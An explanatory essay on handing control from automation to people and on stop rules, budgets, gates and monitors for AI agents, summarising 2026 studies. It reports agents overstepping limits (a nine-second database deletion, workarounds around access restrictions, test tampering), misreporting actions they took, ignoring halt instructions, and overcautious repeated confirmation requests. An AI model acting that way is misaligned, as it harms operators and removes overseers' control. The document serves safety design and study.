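On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* cites the accident as a sign that operators may be unable to assess the situation and retake control when automation fails.

Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot therefore disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, a loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air too steeply. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the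 water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

This handover was abrupt, but it came soon after the speed readings failed, not after hours of the autopilot masking a growing fault. The aircraft was still in level flight, and keeping the nose and engine power steady would probably have kept it there until the readings returned, which they did within about a minute. The co-pilots had to work this out amid a rush of warnings, and neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

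The stall warning then made the situation harder to understand. Its software rejected the sensor data when the measured speed was very low, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. It could start again when a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action. Disconnecting the automation earlier would not have solved these problems. The crew needed to know which readings they could not trust and what they could safely do while they found out more.

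### The early, announced handover

Automation can instead warn people before they have to act. In a simulated driving study, *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover Performance?*, some drivers received a request to watch the road before they had to take over. Without this request, about 18 to 26 percent of drivers took over before looking back at the road, so they were briefly in control of the car without seeing where it was going. With it, fewer than 2.6 percent did. Drivers who had been watching the road also generally took over sooner.

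Drivers in *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* responded fastest when the second warning came five or seven seconds after the first, and more slowly when it came after three or nine. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their review of 100 articles, with extra time improving takeovers up to a point but an unnecessarily long period making them worse. Drivers may also take a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long each driver will need in a given situation and add a margin.

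An agent could do the same. Suppose a database has used 85 percent of its disk at 3:00 and usage rises by one percentage point every two minutes, so the disk will be full at 3:30. If the agent calls an engineer at 3:00 and she needs 5 minutes to log in, 10 to understand the problem and 10 to roll back the release, she finishes with 5 minutes to spare. If she takes 15 minutes to log in, she finishes 5 minutes too late. The agent should therefore allow for a slow response when it decides when to call, and it may have to call while it still has other fixes to try.

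### What a responder needs in order to resume

The engineer in this example spends ten minutes understanding the problem, and a good handover can shorten that. In Bainbridge's account, operators who arrived early needed conclusions about the plant more than raw readings, which suggests that a handover should also emphasize conclusions. An agent that passes on 4,000 lines of logs leaves most of the work of interpreting them to the engineer.

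| What the engineer needs | An example from the payment service | What may happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the system | Payments have taken nine seconds since the 2:40 release; all other services are normal | She begins with the wrong service |
| What the agent tried | It raised the connection limit from 50 to 100 and restarted the service at 2:50, with no improvement | She repeats a failed repair |
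| What is still unverified | It assumed a shortage of connections and did not check the release's database queries | She inherits the agent's mistake |
| What is still running | The new limit is in force, and one restart is still in the queue | The restart interrupts her own repair |
| How long is left | The disk will be full at about 3:30 | She investigates for too long, or rushes |

Unverified assumptions are probably the easiest to leave out, because an agent that has mistaken a guess for a fact will report it as a fact. The handover report should therefore give the evidence for each important conclusion, so the engineer can see where there is none. Bainbridge also stressed that a person must know which tasks the computer is dealing with, since otherwise nobody is clearly responsible for them. The safest course for an agent is to cancel or pause its remaining actions before it hands over,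 and to list any it could not cancel.

Estimates of the time left need a margin. In one incident in Sillito and Pope's sample, the responders gave several public estimates of the repair time, which proved too optimistic. Other reports in the sample describe missing measurements, and useful messages lost among unrelated errors from other systems. An agent working from the same data may not know the state of the system either, and should say so when it doesn't. Several of the lessons concerned notification systems that failed at the same time as the main system, so a handover needs a second way to reach the engineer.

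*Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes two aids that designers of drone control systems have tested for operators who return after an interruption. One was a short replay of recent events, and the other was a timeline with the important events marked. A timeline would suit operations well, because monitoring tools already record when each release, restart and alarm happened.

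The evidence on engineers is much weaker than the evidence on drivers. The incident in which automation failed and responders struggled to restore the service by hand fits Bainbridge's argument, but we can't tell from one report how much faster engineers in regular practice would have been. Researchers could stage the same failed repair for several on-call teams, some of which still do repairs by hand, and measure how long each team takes to reach a correct diagnosis. They could also vary what the agent's report includes to see which items save time.

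### What it costs to keep people able to take over

To address lost skill, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impractical, train on a simulator. The finding that drivers respond faster after an earlier takeover supports this, but those drivers had practised earlier in the same experiment, and an engineer may need the skill months after practising.

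Practice takes time and can make the service worse. If the payment team repaired one in ten of its 1,200 yearly faults by hand, each of the six engineers would get 20 more repairs a year. If each repair took 20 minutes longer than the agent's, customers would have 40 more hours of degraded service a year. Drills on a test system avoid degrading the service, but engineers can't rehearse unforeseen faults. Bainbridge therefore wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also noted the irony that the most successful automation, which rarely needs people, may need the greatest investment in training them.

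Another way to maintain skill is to leave people some of the decisions every day. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored levels of automation between full manual and full computer control for this purpose. The agent could diagnose faults and let an engineer choose the repair, which would keep her on the safer side of the boundary Onnasch and colleagues identified. But she would then have to be available for every fault, including routine ones at night, and the company would lose much of the speed it bought the agent for. Onnasch and colleagues found no middle level that gave the benefits without the drawbacks.

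A staged handover takes less of people's time, but it only works if the automation can detect when it is nearing its limit. The automation will sometimes alert engineers to problems it would have solved, and each unnecessary alert makes them a little less responsive to the next. A staged handover also doesn't help with sudden failures. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to step in, even with a warning.

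Bainbridge thought failures that fast needed an automatic response, whatever it cost. If a reliable one was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. Automation should shut a system down without waiting for a person if doing so is simple and cheap. Otherwise, as with an aircraft in flight, something has to keep the system stable until people are ready to take over.

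The payment service could have such a state, for example by accepting orders and charging the cards later. If it can run like this for eight hours, it matters much less whether the engineer needs five minutes or fifty. The company would have to build this second way of working and test it regularly, and would lose some money when delayed charges fail. An engineer would also have to return the service to normal afterwards, which is another difficult task that engineers rarely get to practise.

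## How is a stop rule built so that it works?

An engineer who needs fifteen minutes to log in cannot be the only way to stop an agent. Software has to make some stops by itself, so it needs stop rules it can apply mechanically. A colleague can reasonably be told to "escalate if the repair isn't working", but a program can't apply that rule until somebody has decided which measurement shows that a repair isn't working and how long to wait.

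### What can trigger a stop

Bilal and colleagues list six common triggers. The examples here come from the payment service.

| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| A spent budget | The agent has used all twenty of its tool calls, and payments are still slow |
| Missing evidence | The log store is down, so the agent can't see whether the errors began with the release |
| A failed gate | The gate refuses a restart because another team is changing the same service |
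| Repeated contradictory observations | One monitoring tool shows normal response times and another shows slow ones, three times running |
| Ambiguity that the agent cannot resolve | Two releases went out together, and either could explain the errors |
| A request beyond the agent's authority | The next step would edit the database, which the agent may only read |

Budgets and limits of authority are easy to automate, because a program only has to count calls or compare a tool's name with a list. Contradiction and ambiguity have to be defined first. For network changes, Bilal and colleagues treat a case as ambiguous when two changes pass every check but would send some traffic along different paths. The agent must then ask the operator which one to make. The same test works for the two releases. Undoing either would pass the checks, but the shop would end up running different software depending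 on which was undone, so the agent should ask, however sure it is of its guess.

Ending the run after a failed gate is safer than letting the agent try something else, because an agent that can keep trying will sometimes get a bad request through. If a gate wrongly passes one bad request in ten, and the attempts are independent, an agent that makes five bad requests has a 41 percent chance of getting at least one through.

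### Budgets for calls, time and risk

In Bilal and colleagues' scheme, a budget has four parts:

$$B = (B^{\text{tool}}, B^{\text{tok}}, B^{\text{time}}, B^{\text{risk}})$$

They limit tool calls, tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), time and risk. The running totals for calls, tokens and time must stay within their limits:

$$\sum_i c(\tau_i) \le B^{\text{tool}}, \qquad \sum_i \ell_i \le B^{\text{tok}}, \qquad \sum_i \Delta t_i \le B^{\text{time}}$$

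Here $c(\tau_i)$ is how much the agent's $i$-th tool call counts toward the budget, $\ell_i$ is the number of tokens the agent uses at that step, and $\Delta t_i$ is the time the step takes. Some calls can count more than others. If a log query counts as 1 and a restart as 5, a budget of 20 allows ten queries and two restarts.

The limit on risk applies to each change separately:

$$\Pr\big(V_{\Pi,\mathcal{I}}(a_t, E) = 1\big) \le \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = B^{\text{risk}}$$

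In this formula, $a_t$ is the agent's proposed change and $E$ is the evidence it has collected. $V$ equals 1 if the change would break a policy $\Pi$ or an invariant $\mathcal{I}$ (a condition that must always hold, such as "at least seven machines are serving customers"). The agent may make the change only if the probability of a violation is at most $\epsilon$.

Small risks add up over many changes. If $\epsilon$ is 1 percent and the agent makes 100 changes a year, each independently carrying that risk, the chance of at least one violation is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63 percent. To keep the yearly chance below 1 percent, the agent's designers could add up the estimated risks and suspend the agent when the sum reaches 1 percent. The 100 changes could then carry an average risk of at most 0.01 percent each.

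The estimates are hard to obtain. Bilal and colleagues want them to come from a stated range of incidents and an independent check for violations, not from the language model. They prefer fixed limits where available. A rule such as "never restart more than two machines at once" needs no estimate.

### The algorithm, step by step

Bilal and colleagues combine these parts in a short algorithm for an agent that makes a plan and then carries it out. The algorithm's inputs are the incident, the permitted tools, the policies and invariants, the evidence the agent must collect, the budgets and the stop rules.

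1. The program starts with no evidence, no hypotheses and all budget counters at zero.
2. As long as the incident is unresolved, the program checks the stop rules. If one fires, the run ends with an escalation or a rollback, and the program passes on the evidence.
3. The agent produces a plan, which is a list of tool calls.
4. The program checks the plan against policy and escalates if the plan fails.
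5. The program takes the calls one at a time. If a tool is not on the permitted list, it denies the call and escalates.
6. It updates the budget counters. If a counter exceeds its limit, it stops and escalates.
7. If the call would change the live system, it must pass the gate. If the gate refuses, the program rejects the action, proposes safe alternatives and escalates.
8. The program runs the call, adds the result to the evidence, and updates the hypotheses and the description of the incident. It then goes back to step 5 for the next call.
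9. After the last call, it goes back to step 2. Once the incident is over, it returns the diagnosis, the next safe actions and the evidence.

A forbidden deletion never runs, because the checks come before each call. However, the program checks the stop rules only between plans. If the second call of a ten-call plan returns contradictory readings, the other eight still run unless another check blocks them. The gate has access to the new evidence, but it can protect the live system only if somebody has designed it to check for contradictions.

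If a plan contains four changes and the gate rejects the third, the first two stay in force. For network updates, Bilal and colleagues require every intermediate state to satisfy the invariants, so a plan that meets this requirement can stop after any step. Another gap in step 2 is that the algorithm sends other changes through the gate but not rollbacks.

The loop is guaranteed to end if the budget counters only go up, the limits are finite, and the stop rules fire when a counter reaches its limit or the retries run out. For example, if the limit is 20 calls and every plan contains at least one call, the program can complete at most 20 plans before step 6 ends the run.

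Bilal and colleagues point out that this guarantee fails if the agent can produce an empty or repeated plan without advancing a counter. If the plan is empty, step 5 has no calls to process, so the program returns to step 2 in the same state and can loop forever. A call that never returns would also block the loop, because the program checks the time only before each call. A separate timer that ends the run after ten minutes covers both cases, because it runs regardless of what the agent does.

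The algorithm is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Anyone who builds it must also decide how to handle simultaneous runs, retries, calls that partly fail, and changes that need a second action to undo them.

### What the gate checks

Bilal and colleagues suggest a gate for network changes that combines a policy check, a check of the invariants and a limit on a risk score:

$$\text{Risk}(\Delta) = \alpha\,\text{Blast}(\Delta) + \beta\,\text{Novelty}(\Delta) + \gamma\,(1 - \text{Coverage}(\Delta))$$

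For a proposed change $\Delta$, *blast* estimates how much of the system the change could affect, *novelty* is how far it departs from changes known to be safe, and *coverage* is how much of the change the tests exercise. The operator chooses the weights and the limit.

Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the limit is 0.25. A restart that affects a fifth of the payment machines, with novelty 0.1 and coverage 0.9, scores 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.15 and passes. If the tests cover only 40 percent of the change, the score rises to 0.30 and the gate blocks the restart.

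In a weighted sum, a good value for one factor can offset a bad value for another. With these weights, a familiar and fully tested restart of half the machines scores exactly 0.25 and passes, even though the other half can't carry the service's traffic. The invariant check has to catch this, but it covers only what its designers have modelled. Bilal and colleagues warn that the check can't guarantee a correct result if the evidence is out of date or the checker has a fault.

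### Pausing for a named reason

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes informed abstention, in which the agent pauses when a specific precondition for its next action is unmet. The pause identifies that precondition, leads to a definite next step and leaves a record. The preconditions come from the operation the agent is about to perform and don't depend on how sure the model is, since a confident agent can be wrong.

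They describe three kinds of gap. In a *specification gap*, a required input is missing. If a manager tells a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus", the agent may not know which Sarah, how much or why, and it should ask for exactly those details. In a *verification gap*, the agent can't confirm the state of the system or whether its last action worked. It should make one limited check and hand over to a person if it still can't tell. In an *authority gap*, nobody has approved a particular high-impact step. The agent should prepare the step, state exactly what the step will change, and wait for approval.

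The agent at PocketOS guessed that its deletion would affect only a test environment. It had a verification gap and probably an authority gap too. A precondition such as "confirm which environment this volume belongs to" would have exposed the guess.

Named preconditions don't catch a wrong diagnosis. When the payment agent keeps adding database connections, it has identified the new setting, can confirm that it took effect, and has permission to change it. Every precondition holds, but the repair still does harm. A limit of two attempts is a better defence here because it applies whether or not the agent detects its mistake.

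### Why the rule is enforced outside the agent

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian put their checks in a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, rather than writing all these rules into the agent's instructions. Text in a log file or support ticket can cause a model to ignore its instructions, and the model may also misapply them without any such text. The program runs the same checks on every call, whatever led the model to make it.

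The comparison of the two approaches covered seven models and 144 simulated scenarios from human resources and infrastructure operations. In 120 scenarios the agent should have paused, and the other 24 were matched cases that supplied the missing precondition, so the agent should have gone ahead. With no policy, GPT-4o avoided 53 percent of the hazardous actions and completed 79 percent of the safe ones. With the policy in its instructions, it avoided 83 percent of the hazardous actions but completed only 4 percent of the safe ones, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. With the intercepting program, it avoided 90 percent of the hazardous actions and completed 92 percent of the safe ones.

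Across the seven models, the program stopped between 87.5 and 91 percent of hazardous actions, while the agents completed between 75 and 92 percent of safe ones. The second range is imprecise because each of the 24 scenarios counts for about four percentage points. Enforcement outside the agent still involved a language model, since a second model judged whether the user had approved the step. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend giving such a model only the user's latest message, but the test gave it the whole conversation, which gives misleading text more chances to reach it.

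In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents that also favours controls outside the model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC warned organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, because these can be bypassed or prove too weak. For riskier uses, it recommended isolating agents and blocking their network connections by default where possible.

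In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies responsible for standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, published voluntary guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, but it may also apply to those that deploy them. The agencies recommend enforcing a control policy automatically and having ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly. They also advise designers to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The guidance does not include measurements of how well these practices work.

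An intercepting program can block only the calls that pass through it. If the agent can open a command line and finds a working access token in a file, it can reach the cloud provider by another route. The safest arrangement is to give the agent no credentials for the live system. The agent instead sends each request to a separate program, which holds the credentials and carries out the request if the gate allows it. The agent's environment should also contain no stray tokens, and its network should reach only approved addresses.

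### Can the stop happen in time?

A stop prevents harm only if the whole process finishes before the harm occurs:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{execute}} + t_{\text{settle}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Stopping time starts when the agent takes the harmful step. Detection lasts until an alarm goes off, and the decision lasts from then until a person or a rule orders a halt. Execution is the time the order takes to reach the agent and cut it off. Settling is the time it then takes for work already under way to finish or be cancelled.

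Suppose the payment agent adds too many database connections, and the database will become unusable in 240 seconds. The alarm needs three bad readings a minute apart, so detection takes up to 180 seconds. An automatic rule decides in 1 second, cutting off the agent takes 5, and queries already running need another 30 to finish. The total is 216 seconds, which leaves 24 to spare. If an engineer has to confirm the halt and takes five minutes to respond, the total is 515 seconds, which is 275 too late. Readings every 20 seconds would speed up detection, but brief fluctuations would then cause more false stops.

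These figures should describe slow cases, not typical ones. If each of the four stages finishes within its limit 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four will do so only about 81 percent of the time.

When people decide whether to stop, a default can limit how long the decision takes. OpenAI has such a rule for its most severe monitoring alerts, according to Gulf News. The rule pauses the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false, so a missed page also leads to a pause.

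Some actions finish before any halt can take effect. OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Even if detection and the decision to halt had been instant, a halt that took 35 seconds would have come 26 seconds too late. The 35 seconds also exclude the time that commands already sent take to finish.

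A fast, irreversible action therefore needs a gate before it runs. Designers can also lengthen the time to harm, as Railway did after the PocketOS deletion by making deletion requests reversible for 48 hours. Changing machines in small groups also buys time, because most of the service remains untouched while the change is tested on the first group.

### What has to happen after a stop

A payment instruction, like a restart queued in another system, remains active after the agent that sent it is halted. Gulf News points out that somebody must then find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to cancel. According to the NCSC's advice, emergency controls may need to restrict the agent's network access and cut its link to the infrastructure that runs the model, as well as end its processes. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the aim is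 to be able to "pull the plug" immediately.

AWS recommends that automation save a copy of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations before revoking its credentials. Investigators need that copy, and the list of pending operations shows what might still take effect. But the agent can act until its credentials are revoked, so a copy that takes ten seconds would leave time for a nine-second deletion. A gate could refuse all new changes before the copy begins, and automation could revoke the credentials once the copy is saved.

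Revoking credentials can also leave work half done. If the agent was halfway through replacing ten machines, it can no longer finish or reverse the work. The program or person responsible for reaching the safe state therefore needs credentials that the stop doesn't revoke.

A rollback can restore the old software, but it can't unsend an email or return money to a customer's card. Those effects need a further action, such as a correction or a refund, which can also fail or reach the wrong person. Before an agent is allowed to act, its designers should list which of its actions a rollback reverses, which need a separate correction, and which nobody can undo.

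A stop that is too broad also does harm. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations may suspend a whole system unnecessarily when they can't tell how far an AI incident has spread. If the payment company can't tell which of its agents sent a faulty command, it may have to halt all of them, including those keeping other services running. Giving each agent its own identity and records makes a narrower stop possible.

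Outsiders sometimes notice a problem before the operator does. The NCSC advises organisations to make their agents' activity easy for others to trace back to them, and NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a channel for receiving outside reports. Both would have been useful during the break-in at Hugging Face. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the US guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

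### When may the agent start again?

The first retry after a lost connection can be the riskiest moment. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* gives the example of a hospital's purchasing agent that orders medical supplies just before its connection drops. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives. When the connection returns, the agent's record shows it is still waiting for confirmation. If it tries again, the hospital gets a second shipment, and if it cancels everything unfinished, it may delay supplies patients need.

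The same thing can happen with payments. Suppose the service was waiting for confirmation of 200 card charges when it stopped, and 150 of them had gone through. If the service retries them all, it charges 150 customers twice. If it writes them all off, the shop loses 50 sales, and 150 customers have paid for orders that the shop treats as never received. The only good option is to compare the shop's records with the bank's.

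Engineers can make retries safer by giving each transaction a unique number, so that the bank recognises a repeated request and doesn't charge the card again. This is called idempotency. But the bank may keep the numbers for only a day, in which case it would treat a retry after a long weekend as a new charge. Approvals also go out of date. A manager who approved a purchase on Friday may not want it on Monday if a colleague has since bought the goods by phone.

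People also need to be able to restrict the agent while other systems are down. If the agent and its override both depend on the same login service, one failure can disable both. During a Microsoft 365 outage in November 2026, the council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online counters closed over the weekend even though Microsoft had begun restoring service. It reopened them one by one after checks. The outage did not involve an AI agent, but operators of agents will also have to decide when to resume, since a provider's recovery doesn't show that a customer's own work is in order.

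The October guidance includes conditions for restarting an agent, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Operators should confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk. The agencies also want a policy for shutting agents down if monitoring fails or someone tampers with it. Otherwise an agent could keep running unobserved until monitoring is restored.

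Restarting an agent should not reset its budgets. If an agent with a limit of 20 calls gets a fresh 20 each time an engineer restarts it, three restarts allow 80 calls on the same fault. The system should count usage per incident, and an engineer who wants to raise the limit should have to do so explicitly.

### An agent that rolls back releases

A small example shows how these pieces fit together. The payment company replaces its general repair agent with one whose only possible change to the live system is to roll the payment service back to the previous release. The service still has ten machines and needs seven to carry its traffic. The agent has no credentials for these machines. It sends requests to a separate program, the executor, which contains the gate and performs the rollback.

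| Part of the design | Choice |
|---|---|
| Authority | Read logs, measurements and release records; request a rollback of the payment service within 60 minutes of a release |
| Required evidence | Payments became slower or failed more often after the release |
| Gate | Only one release in the past hour; no change to the database layout; the old version has passed a test with the current settings and data; at least seven machines stay in service throughout |
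| Budgets | 20 tool calls and 10 minutes before a request; one rollback per release; two machines at a time |
| Triggers before the rollback | A spent budget, missing or contradictory evidence, a refused request, two possible culprits, or a step outside the agent's authority |
| Triggers during the rollback | The restored machines fail more payments than the others; monitoring stops working |
| Safe state | Every machine runs one complete version; at least seven serve customers; no command is waiting; new releases are on hold; an engineer has the agent's report |

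The gate reads the release records directly instead of relying on the agent's summary. Its conditions come from earlier incidents, including a rollback that produced an untested combination of settings. They will also cause false stops. The gate will wait for an engineer even when a change to the database layout is harmless, or when two releases went out within an hour but only one could plausibly be at fault.

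The executor replaces the software on two machines, which takes 30 seconds, and then monitors them for two minutes before it starts on the next two. If the old version is faulty, detection takes 60 seconds, the decision takes 1, the order to halt takes 5, and payments already in progress take 30 to finish. The stop is therefore complete after 96 seconds, before the executor changes another machine, and the fault affects about a fifth of payments.

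The full rollback takes 12.5 minutes at this pace. Watching each pair for only one minute would cut this to 7.5 minutes, but a stop would then come after the next pair had gone out of service. The company has to weigh five extra minutes of slow payments after every faulty release against more damage in the rarer case where the rollback itself is a mistake.

The rollback can stop after any pair, because both versions work with the same database and each machine runs only one of them. The mixed state is therefore safe to wait in if the fault only slows payments, but not if many payments are failing. If more than 5 percent are still failing when the agent stops, the executor switches the service to accepting orders and charging the cards later. The company has to build and run this fallback separately from the payment releases, because the faulty release could otherwise break it too.

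## How well do current AI agents judge when to stop?

The limits around the rollback agent work even if the agent never notices that it is stuck. But nobody can write a limit for every situation, so agents' own judgment about when to stop also matters. In 2026 several research groups measured this directly, mostly in simulated environments. They found that agents usually had the evidence that they should stop, but often carried on.

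### Agents that are stuck

*Knowing When to Stop* introduces ImpasseBench, a test of what coding agents do when something outside their control blocks their work. The researchers took 102 bug-fixing tasks that an agent could solve and added one of twelve blockers to the agent's environment. Six were lasting barriers that only outside help could remove, such as a read-only disk or a missing software package. Three prevented the agent from testing its fix but still let it write one. Two were brief faults that cleared when the agent tried again, and in the last case the bug was already gone. With this mix, an agent does badly if it always gives up at the first error or never gives up at all.

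Eight models produced 19,371 runs, each limited to 80 steps. Fixed rules marked the step at which the agent had enough evidence to recognise a lasting problem. For example, when a connection is lost briefly, two calls fail and the third succeeds, so the rule for a lasting loss requires three failures in a row. Agents could always stop honestly, because even the basic tools let them end the run and state that they had not verified their work.

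Where only outside help could remove the barrier, agents collected enough evidence to stop in 98.6 percent of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They still used up the whole budget in 33.5 percent of runs. After they had enough evidence, they made 39 more tool calls on average, and only a fifth of runs ended within the next ten steps. In 3.8 percent of runs, the agent tried something the researchers class as unsafe, such as getting around an access restriction or tampering with the tests. Every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

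In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in the Python library sqlparse, but the source folder was read-only and belonged to the administrator account. The agent tried to edit the file, saw who owned it, and tried to change the permissions, but the system refused both changes. At that point the agent could have known that only someone with higher privileges could help. This was step 13 according to the scoring record, but step 5 in the paper's illustration of the run. The agent made 67 more calls, tried unsafe workarounds at steps 69 and 74, and stopped only when its budget ran out.

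The researchers then repeated the runs with an extra tool for escalating to a person and an instruction to use it for lasting problems. On the sqlparse task, the same model still made 30 calls after it had enough evidence, but at step 43 it sent a ticket that described the restriction and asked for write access. Across all the lasting barriers, the share of runs that hit the limit fell from 34.0 to 6.7 percent. (The 34.0 figure differs from 33.5 because it covers only cases where the agent had enough evidence both with and without the tool.) The share of runs with an unsafe request after the agent had enough evidence fell from 3.89 to 0.68 percent.

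| Model | Solved with no blocker (%) | Hit the limit, no escalation tool (%) | Hit the limit, with the tool (%) | Sent a ticket, with the tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 93.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7 | 48.8 | 12.2 | 82.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8 | 90.4 | 25.8 | 68.9 |
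| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9 | 87.1 | 13.8 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 19.7 |

Coding skill doesn't predict these results. The two strongest models never hit the limit without the tool, and the two weakest rarely did. The Qwen models usually ended the run themselves and reported that they had not verified the fix. Those reports are honest, but they don't get anyone to remove the barrier.

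The tool also caused some false stops. In 10 of 816 runs where the connection failed only briefly, the agent escalated without writing a fix, although the connection was about to recover. Nine of the ten were GPT-5.6 Terra runs.

#### A monitor for a model that ignores the tool

Because Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the escalation tool, the researchers built a monitor outside the model. It uses simple rules to find patterns in the tool results, such as a refused edit and a refused permission change on the same administrator-owned file. When it finds one, it adds a reminder that lists the evidence, along with a partly completed ticket. The agent can still ignore the reminder and carry on.

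They tested the monitor on 102 new tasks with five of the lasting barriers. Whenever the agent escalated, a script removed the barrier and let the agent resume. The monitor raised the share of runs with an escalation from 16.3 to 42.5 percent, and the share of tasks eventually solved from 7.6 to 21.8 percent.

These averages include lost connections, for which the monitor gives no reminder because it can't distinguish a lasting outage from a brief one. On the other four barriers, whose patterns the monitor's designers had described, the number of solved tasks rose from 7 to 85 out of 408. More than half of that gain came from one barrier, source files that the agent could not write to.

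The researchers also wanted to show that the monitor did no harm on tasks without a blocker. The success rate on those tasks fell from 50.3 to 49.0 percent, which missed the standard they had set in advance. But the monitor never sent a reminder in those runs, so the difference is probably due to chance.

A timely stop can still lead to a poor handover. An AI judge rated 3,149 of the tickets from the main experiment. Nearly all identified the barrier and the help required, but 35.7 percent only partly described what the agent had done and what it had verified. An engineer who receives such a ticket may have to repeat the agent's work. Nobody has checked the judge's ratings against human ratings.

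*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, which it examined using AI-assisted annotation. Most of the runs already contained evidence that would have stopped them if an agent had used it, but none did. In a third of the runs, something detected the problem, but this never led to a response that removed the bad state.

### Telling when to act from when to decline

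In ImpasseBench, a barrier makes the task impossible. In many other cases, an agent should stop even though nothing prevents it from carrying on. For example, the payment agent keeps adding database connections when it should stop, because each change succeeds.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such cases with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair are identical except for one detail that makes the second wrong to carry out, such as a missing instruction, a conflict between two records or a failed tool. The agent has to do the first task and either decline the second or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always declines gets no pair completely right, and one that chooses at random gets at most a quarter of the pairs right.

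Each of 17 models attempted every task once. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5 percent of pairs, and the average across models was 45.7 percent. On average, models completed 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have done, but declined only 59.1 percent of the tasks they should have declined.

Claude Opus 4.7 came within 0.1 points of the best score, but with different strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90.5 percent of the tasks it should have done and declined 65.4 percent of those it should not have done, while Opus 4.7 completed 76.5 percent and declined 79.0 percent. Both models also get about 0.56 on the StopScore that Bilal and colleagues proposed, even if we count every uncompleted task as a false stop, which is too harsh. A company whose agent can delete data would probably prefer Opus 4.7, while one whose agent only drafts reports might prefer Gemini.

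Models did best when they lacked a tool that the task required, getting 67 percent of pairs right, and worst when two sources of evidence conflicted, getting 28 percent right. The low score matters for operations, where monitoring tools often disagree. Models were also no more careful with tasks that would have altered the environment, declining or asking for clarification in about 63 percent of them, compared with 62 percent of tasks that only called for information.

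When the reason to decline appeared only after the agent had started work, the agent had already seen it in a tool result in 74 percent of the failures. This matches the main result of ImpasseBench. In a few cases the agent took an irreversible action before it recognised the problem. Several models that had to cancel a flight and book another cancelled first, and only then noticed that the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other.

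In 2.6 percent of the tasks they should have declined, agents took the action and then claimed they hadn't. An engineer who read only the agent's report would think nothing had changed.

Language models wrote the tasks and the environments, and GPT-5.4, one of the tested models, also judged the agents' replies. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94 to 98 percent of them well designed, so poor tasks are unlikely to explain the low scores.

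### When someone tells the agent to stop

An agent that misjudges the situation might still stop when told to. Munirathinam (2026) tested this in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* by asking agents to check a server's disk, memory, load and busiest processes. After its first or second command, each agent received an instruction to stop issuing commands and report what it had done. The instruction appeared either at the end of the command's output or as a separate message.

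GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 runs, regardless of when the halt message arrived or whether it appeared in the conversation or in a command's output. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was roughly the rest of the task. All 20 final reports from the conversation runs mentioned the message, so those agents had noticed it and finished the task anyway. None of the 20 reports from the command-output runs mentioned it.

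The result depends heavily on the model. When the halt appeared in the command's output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. The timing of the request also seems to matter, as the same two OpenAI models declined tasks at the outset far more often than they abandoned tasks already under way. In another of Munirathinam's experiments, where a login message prohibited automated access, they withdrew in 35 of 40 runs.

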